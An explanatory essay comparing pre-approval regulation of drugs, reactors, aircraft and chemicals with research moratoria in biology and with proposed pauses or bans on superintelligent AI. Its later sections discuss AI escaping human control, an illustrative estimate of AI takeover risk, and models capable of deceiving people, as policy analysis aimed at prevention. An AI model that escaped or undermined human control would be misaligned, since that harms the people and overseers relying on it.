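A company now begins with laboratory tests, usually including some on animals. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people, and it may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people and is used to find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, which gives early evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 people. Each phase exposes more people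 only after the previous one has reduced the uncertainty. This approach suits medicines because a drug can harm only those who take it, or their unborn children, so a small trial does limited damage.

Trials of this size miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. The regulator therefore still needs reports from ordinary use after approval, and the power to withdraw a drug.

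The standard of proof also depends on what the drug is for. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on the market. The FDA did approve it, in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict measures to keep pregnant women from taking it. In this law, "safe" has always meant that the expected benefit to the patient justifies the risk, not that the drug is harmless.

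### Taking permission back

Withdrawing a drug has taken much longer than refusing one. The 1962 law applied to drugs already on sale, so the FDA had to check whether more than 3,400 products it had approved on evidence of safety alone also worked. By 1984 officials had classified about 1,050 of them as ineffective.

A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing. The drug may stay on sale while the case is open, so delay no longer keeps it off the market as it does before approval. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on a group of hormone combinations, in a case with a 1976 docket number. A few cases are still open.

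### Reactors, aircraft and chemicals

Other industries put the same parts together differently.

| Regime | Permission comes before | What the builder must show | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines, 1938–62 | Sale | Safety | Sale goes ahead after 60 days |
| US medicines since 1962 | First human trial, then sale | An acceptable trial plan, then safety and effectiveness | The trial may start after 30 days, but sale may not |
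| US nuclear plants (two-step route) | Construction, then operation | Reasonable assurance of public safety | Work stops at that stage |
| US airliners | Commercial use of a new design | Compliance with airworthiness standards | The design stays out of service |
| EU chemicals (registration) | Making or importing a tonne or more a year | A complete set of required data | Production may start after three weeks |

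The traditional American route for licensing a nuclear plant has two steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant a construction permit while some safety features still need research, as long as the applicant has a research programme and there is reasonable assurance that it will settle the open questions before the plant is finished. Before the reactor can run, the applicant must get an operating licence by showing that the completed plant is safe.

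In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a permit of this kind for the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once the owners had spent millions, the momentum would be on their side and no agency would want to leave them with a useless plant. Collingridge described the same dilemma in his book 19 years later. Fermi 1 received its licence, and in 1966 it had a partial meltdown that injured nobody.

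A builder can also lose the money it spends on a plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation plans, and the plant closed without entering commercial service. Since 1989, a company has been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. The company must then show that the finished plant matches the design.

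The main approval for an airliner is the type certificate, which covers its design. The manufacturer has to show, among other things, that any failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. That is as strict as the most demanding end of the highest safety level for electronic controls. The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to judge compliance on its behalf.

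This process can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were still relying on the earlier description. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

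According to a congressional investigation published in 2020, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds to a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

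The FAA also had the power to withdraw permission and was slow to use it. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Regulators always depend partly on the builder, who knows the machine best. Oversight failed here because the people independent enough to object lacked information held by employees of Boeing, which was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

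The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". Under the old rules, companies had to test new chemicals but could keep selling about 100,000 already on the market in 1981, which gave them a reason to keep using the untested ones. REACH applies to both new and existing chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

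Registration is weaker than approval. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every file is complete but examines the quality of only some. A German review in 2015 found shortcomings in more than half of the files it checked for the highest-volume chemicals. The EU is stricter with the most dangerous substances. Once officials put one on a special list, companies must stop using it by a set date unless they get permission for a particular use.

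### The safety case

Under most of these regimes, the regulator specifies what the builder must test. That works badly for a unique installation, because the regulator may not have thought of its particular dangers. An alternative is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

British nuclear and chemical plants already used safety cases when the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a loose plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas leaked out and exploded, and 167 men died. The crew had switched off the automatic start on the firefighting water pumps to protect divers nearby. Other platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines while Piper Alpha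 burned.

A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test whether an operator managed safety well. He recommended that every operator be required to produce a safety case for each installation. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory offshore, and Britain's railways and armed forces also adopted the method. AI companies have recently begun to try it.

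A safety case has a goal, an argument, evidence and stated assumptions. For Otis's lift, the goal might be that passengers will not be hurt if the rope breaks. The argument is that the brake will grip the rails before the car has fallen far, and the evidence is a series of tests with cut ropes. The assumptions are that nobody overloads the car, the rails are sound and the car's frame is straight. An inspector with a checklist would check only whether the lift has a brake, while someone reading the safety case could ask what would happen if the frame bent. Otis blamed a bent frame when his brake failed to stop a car in time in 1861.

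One weakness of this method is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although its safety case was barely a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, found that the case's writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on a reviewer who tries to find fault with it and has enough knowledge to do so and the authority to refuse it.

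### What approval costs in medicine

Proving safety in advance takes time and money. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages of documents for one drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for a third in 1968.

The best-known estimate of the effect on patients comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. His *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the earlier size of the market and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and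 he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

A shortfall does no harm if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962. If they had, he reasoned, doctors would have learned from experience and demand for each new drug would have dropped within a few years, but it hardly did. He estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300–400 million a year from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because there was less competition on price. They saved roughly $100 million on useless drugs, a figure he thought was too high. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. These figures leave out safety, which he studied separately.

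Peltzman's estimate of the savings looks low compared with the FDA's review. Using the American Medical Association's assessments, he classed only 8 of 80 new chemical entities from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective, whereas the FDA's reviewers rejected about 30% of older products. The two groups differ because the FDA also reviewed combinations of existing drugs, which medical experts criticised heavily. Peltzman left these combinations out of this comparison, so he may have missed some of the worst purchases.

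Other economists disputed his explanation for the decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman blamed regulation for everything his model couldn't explain. Companies may have already made the easier discoveries, and better laboratory methods may have led them to do more tests anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

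To separate these causes, Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and the same scare but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and their statistical estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3 times. Regulation accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost. They attributed the whole British decline to other causes, although Britain had tightened its rules too, so the true effect may be larger. But they had only two years of British figures from before 1962, which is little evidence for a trend.

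William Wardell, a pharmacologist, studied the "drug lag" by comparing which medicines doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Seidman reports that Wardell found Britain had more new drugs, got them sooner and suffered little extra harm. The FDA at first denied that Americans lacked any valuable drug, then partly retracted that denial in 1974. It had approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, largely because one official could block them.

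Practolol, a heart medicine, was one of the drugs that critics said Americans were missing. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. The lag had protected Americans from this drug while depriving them of others. Wardell wanted the FDA to keep its approval process but release drugs earlier to hospitals that could monitor patients closely.

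Later reforms suggest that slow administration caused part of the loss. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Mulligan (2022) cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues that found large gains for patients with minimal loss of safety. Their 2008 study estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need severe warnings or withdrawal later.

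### The dispute over nuclear costs

American nuclear plants cost several times more to build in the 1980s than in the late 1960s. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed regulators who kept adding requirements, often after construction had started. He reported that new rules in the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41% and the piping by 50%. Builders also had to tear out finished work, and interest on their loans grew during the delays.

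In a 2020 study of plants built in the United States, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up about 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules contributed to this, but so did workers waiting for materials and poorly organised sites. These causes are hard to separate, because a rule that changes halfway through a project also disrupts the site.

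Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs had fallen in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, so approval in advance doesn't always make plants more expensive. But South Korea built the same few designs repeatedly, under a state-owned company, and other researchers questioned the data. There is stronger evidence against changing requirements during construction than against having requirements at all. That is a reason to settle them before building starts, which is possible only if people know enough by then.

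### Counting harms that never happened

The effects of delaying a drug are easier to measure than the disasters that regulation prevents. Wardell could list the medicines on sale in Britain, look up when each became available in America and ask doctors what difference it made. But when a company abandons a drug after poor results in animals, nobody learns how many people the drug would have injured, and a company that expects regulators to refuse a drug may never develop it.

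Thalidomide is a rare case where we can estimate the harm a regulator prevented, because other countries sold the drug. West Germany had roughly 5,000 affected births. The United States had more than four times as many births overall, so if Americans had used the drug as freely, about 20,000 babies might have been affected. Without the foreign victims, Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide would have appeared in the statistics only as a delay to a popular sedative.

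Rare disasters also distort studies like Peltzman's. Suppose the 1962 amendments cost patients $300 million a year and prevent one disaster with 10,000 victims every 30 years. That is $9 billion per disaster prevented, or $900,000 per victim. If such a disaster would otherwise happen only once in 300 years, the cost is $9 million per victim. Many people would accept the first cost and reject the second, but a decade of data can't show which estimate is right.

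Politicians have the opposite bias. Seidman argues that Congress responds to victims it can see, and people injured by a dangerous drug can testify at a hearing. When a patient dies because a good drug came late, the patient and family usually never know that the delay was the cause. An FDA commissioner complained in 1974 that Congress had never held a hearing to investigate the agency's failure to approve a drug. Economists can therefore undercount the benefits of approval even while regulators are too cautious, so evidence of one problem doesn't rule out the other.

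### Laws that waited for a disaster

Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs after the sulfanilamide deaths and strengthened it after thalidomide. In both cases a bill was already pending and experts had explained why the old law was inadequate, but Congress acted only after people were harmed. Massachusetts regulated boilers after the Brockton explosion, and Britain required offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha.

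American nuclear licensing is an important exception, because Congress set it up in 1954, before the country had any commercial reactors. But lawmakers already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what nuclear energy could do. REACH is a partial exception, since it responded to decades of accumulating evidence instead of one event.

Waiting for a disaster before making law is tolerable if the disaster is small enough to survive and leaves time to act. Most of thalidomide's victims were abroad, and Congress could still protect Americans. If a technology's first disaster might kill millions or spread everywhere at once, lawmakers would have to act beforehand, on the basis of forecasts, minor accidents and near misses, which have rarely led to legislation.

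Acting early would not guarantee a good law. The 1938 Act was in force when thalidomide arrived, yet it let a company give an unapproved drug to 20,000 people. Congress closed that gap because the harm had exposed it. The first licensing law for a far more dangerous technology would probably have gaps too, and someone would have to find them before they led to an accident.

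## Stopping work until controls exist: moratoria in biology and in AI

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work before an accident happened or any law required them to. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until they understood the danger or could contain it. Biologists did so, and later resumed the work under controls. Several groups now want a similar pause in AI, where the rewards for continuing are much larger.

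### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes to people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to insert foreign DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Many laboratories could now do such experiments, so Berg's restraint alone could no longer prevent the risk.

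In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to consider writing guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. No scientist appears to have broken the deferral.

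About 150 people, mostly biologists, held that meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Nobody had made most of the organisms yet, so they couldn't measure the risks. Instead, they estimated the risk of each kind of experiment as minimal, low, moderate or high and recommended containment to match. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with anything from ordinary good practice to airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed, uses bacteria too weak to survive outside. The participants advised against a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, even under the strictest containment then available.

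In June 1976 the NIH turned this into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK2 required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million survive or pass on the foreign DNA in tests that imitated escape. Most experiments with mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. Most with monkey DNA required either P3 and EK3 or P4 and EK2, so stricter physical containment could make up for weaker biological containment.

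No EK2 bacterium existed at the time of the Asilomar meeting, so under the guidelines, experiments that needed this control had to wait until someone made it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, took about a year to do so, longer than many at the meeting had expected. One early strain could not build its cell wall properly but survived by coating itself in slime. The strain that the NIH eventually certified needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile in the gut killed it.

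The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Infection specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous germ. NIH scientists had also tested the original fear in a P4 laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

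James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter because the danger had turned out to be small. His judgement relies on information that biologists did not have in 1974 and got partly by waiting. The full deferral lasted seven months, though the strict guidelines that followed slowed some work for years.

Biologists found the NIH guidelines harder to obey once there was money to be made. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard team to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided the strictest containment by building its human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue.

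### Viruses, embryos and mirror bacteria

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus more deadly or more contagious, usually to learn how dangerous strains might arise. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

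The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. According to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, the pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

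In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his science office wrote a stricter policy. He gave the office 120 days, but it missed the deadline. Both pauses covered only federal money, so a laboratory with other funding could continue. In the 2025 order, Trump also asked officials to propose ways of governing research that receives no federal funding.

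The call not to create mirror bacteria came much earlier in the development of a technology. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

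The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody create one, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

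Scientists did not always keep to such agreements. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social consensus. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

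### What let some stops hold

The 1974 deferral needed cooperation from only a small number of laboratories, and many of their leaders knew each other. The scientists who wrote about mirror bacteria included much of the small field that might have built them. By contrast, gene editing was cheap and thousands of laboratories could do it, so a summit could not get a promise from all of them.

Moratoria also worked better when others could see the work. Biologists who broke the 1974 deferral could not have published their results without revealing that they had broken it. During the virus pauses, the government could see who was applying for its funding. He Jiankui kept his work secret until the babies were born, when it was too late to prevent it.

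Most biologists in 1974 stood to lose a few months' lead on a publication. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria gave up very little, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a living cell. The larger prize in the insulin race weakened restraint, even among people who accepted the rules.

Finally, the people who stopped in 1974 knew what would let them start again, and they had a date for the meeting to discuss it. The 2014 virus pause also came with a formal review of risks and benefits. The 2015 condition for gene editing, "broad social consensus", was vaguer. Nobody had said how to measure it, and He Jiankui claimed that his work was ethical.

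These cases are few, and none involved rival armies or companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They are useful evidence of what makes a moratorium easier, but weaker evidence of what makes one possible.

### The proposals for AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same year.

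The October 2025 statement from the same institute dropped the time limit and narrowed the target to superintelligence. It called for a prohibition until the work had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti points to the political range of the statement's signatories, who included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

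In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 20 times that, so the treaty would stop companies from training anything like today's leading models, though they could keep using existing ones. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need monitoring. Countries would track AI chips, keep all but the smallest clusters in facilities that inspectors could monitor, and forbid research that makes superintelligence easier to reach. The ban would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and his colleagues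 accept that the political will does not yet exist.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI development later, but they did not ask anyone to stop.

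Two bills followed in September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote, in the British Parliament on 8 September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), its definition of superintelligence covers any AI that can seriously damage national security because it can disable or get around the human authorities. In an earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

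Under the draft, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system would face up to life in prison. A company would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, the draft also covers what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain skills, such as hacking and manipulating people. Using AI to do AI research with little human direction would be a crime with the same penalties. Following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

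The bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely passes (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were reportedly exploring narrower measures instead (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

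Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date for the second reading of Sobel's bill, the stage when MPs first debate a bill's principles. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

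Sobel also wanted Britain to raise AI safety when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the government has taken a step towards this. On 30 November Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at that year's summit, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but they do not include a ban.

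Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

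The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The race objection

The main objection to these proposals is that if one country stops, a more dangerous rival will build the technology first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view even though he takes the dangers seriously and wants to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came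 to believe otherwise.

He would instead link the pace of development to evidence of safety. One of his legislative proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea for checkpoints, where a model that reaches a given level of ability cannot advance until its developer shows that it has particular safety properties. These are also control-first requirements, but they delay particular steps instead of all development.

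Amodei (2026) also has an objection unrelated to rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the time. Models then were not good enough at deceiving people or acting on their own to be worth studying for those dangers. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. The 1974 pause in biology supports his general point, since biologists used it to classify experiments and design weaker bacteria.

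The US government gives more weight to the AI race with China, and Trump has made winning it a national priority. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes him telling the United Nations that his country rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI". But his government has agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

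China has neither offered to stop nor clearly refused. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who answered Amodei's first essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and reports that President Xi Jinping spoke of AI that will "always remain under human control". An American negotiator could find some common ground in Xi's remark, but it doesn't commit China to anything.

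The strength of the race objection depends on how likely each side thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose two countries can each build superintelligence. If the system escapes control, both lose 1,000. Otherwise, the country that builds it first gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Chance of losing control | Rival stops: build | Rival stops: also stop | Rival builds: build | Rival builds: stop |
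|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 0 | −50 | −145 |
| 20% | −120 | 0 | −200 | −280 |

If the rival builds, building is better than stopping in both rows, as the race objection says. But at 20%, a country that is sure its rival has stopped does best to stop too, so an agreement could last if each side could check on the other. At 5%, each side would be tempted to cheat even if its rival kept its word. With these figures, stopping becomes the better response to a rival that has stopped at about 9%.

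Amodei thinks the risks can be very small with the right choices, which puts him nearer the 5% row. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Miotti is at the other extreme, because he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, in which case a country would gain nothing by building it first. Much of the quarrel about racing China is therefore about whether the technology can be controlled.

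### Three replies

The table shows that verification is essential, and supporters of a ban say verification is possible because advanced AI needs so much equipment. Miotti points out in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite pictures.

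A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, so the draft treaty also requires checks on how countries use their chips. Miotti admits that verification will get harder as algorithms and chips improve, and thinks that within a few years building superintelligence might take too few resources to monitor. Delay could therefore make a treaty impossible to verify.

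Another reply is that a country with a lead can spend some of it on safety. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy American models and could steal their methods. It sets out four ways for the US government to do this:

- Pause improvements altogether, for example by making companies use all of their computing power to serve customers.
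- Reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
- Let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research.
- Have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and cap it at, say, 1% a month.

The group prefers the risk cap in principle but thinks it would be the hardest to run well. In its illustration, which uses made-up but serious numbers, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Slowing down as much as possible while staying ahead of China reduces this to about 40%, so on these figures a domestic slowdown is well worth having but far from enough.

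That is why members of the group want to negotiate first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

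Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period but doubts it would achieve much alone. His group's model predicts that waiting 60 to 90 days between AI models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though the estimate is very uncertain.

Lifland's plan addresses the objection that a pause means surrender, because it includes steps to take if China refuses. Its weak point is that China could negotiate slowly while it caught up, and the United States would have to decide how long to wait. The plan would be more convincing with a deadline, like the meeting that the biologists promised for early 1975.

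### AI against the biological record

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they are concentrated in the United States and China. In that respect, a pause on frontier training would be easier to organise than the deferral of 1974. This advantage shrinks if others can copy the leading models or train similar ones cheaply, which is the same problem Miotti sees for verification.

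Other countries can see the buildings where AI companies work, but a company can change its methods without outsiders knowing, and unlike academic biologists, it can benefit from its work without publishing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that when Anthropic said it had delayed a training run, nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Independent evaluators working inside the companies, an idea Amodei supports, would make a pause easier to check, at least in countries that let them in.

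AI differs most from biology in the rewards for defecting. A biologist who cheated in 1974 might have gained a publication, while a company that kept training AI during a pause could take its rivals' customers, and a government might gain a military advantage. Even a country that only uses AI expects large benefits from it. A committee of British MPs calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. That total includes the benefits of ordinary AI. A ban limited to superintelligence would leave most of those benefits in place, so it would give people less reason to cheat than a general pause would.

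Companies are unlikely to keep to a voluntary pause when the rewards for continuing are this large. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. But if a company will stop only when everyone else does, somebody has to organise the pause, and only governments can punish those who refuse to join.

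The proposals differ most over how a stop would end.

| Proposal | What would end the stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists at a planned meeting, then the NIH |
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months, spent writing safety rules | Not stated |
| Statement, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not stated |
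| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Evidence that development can proceed without catastrophic risk | The member countries |
| British bill | Nothing in the clauses that create the offence | Parliament, by changing the law |
| American bill: advanced AI | Federal safety rules | A new federal department |
| American bill: superintelligence | Nothing, because the ban is permanent | Congress, by changing the law |

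The October 2025 statement has the same weakness as the 2015 statement on gene editing: it gives no way to recognise consensus or public support. Public support can be tested on a small scale. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard while a board of ordinary residents heard evidence for several months. The board approved the research with extra safeguards. Nobody has yet proposed an equally definite test for superintelligence, and scientists may disagree about its safety for decades.

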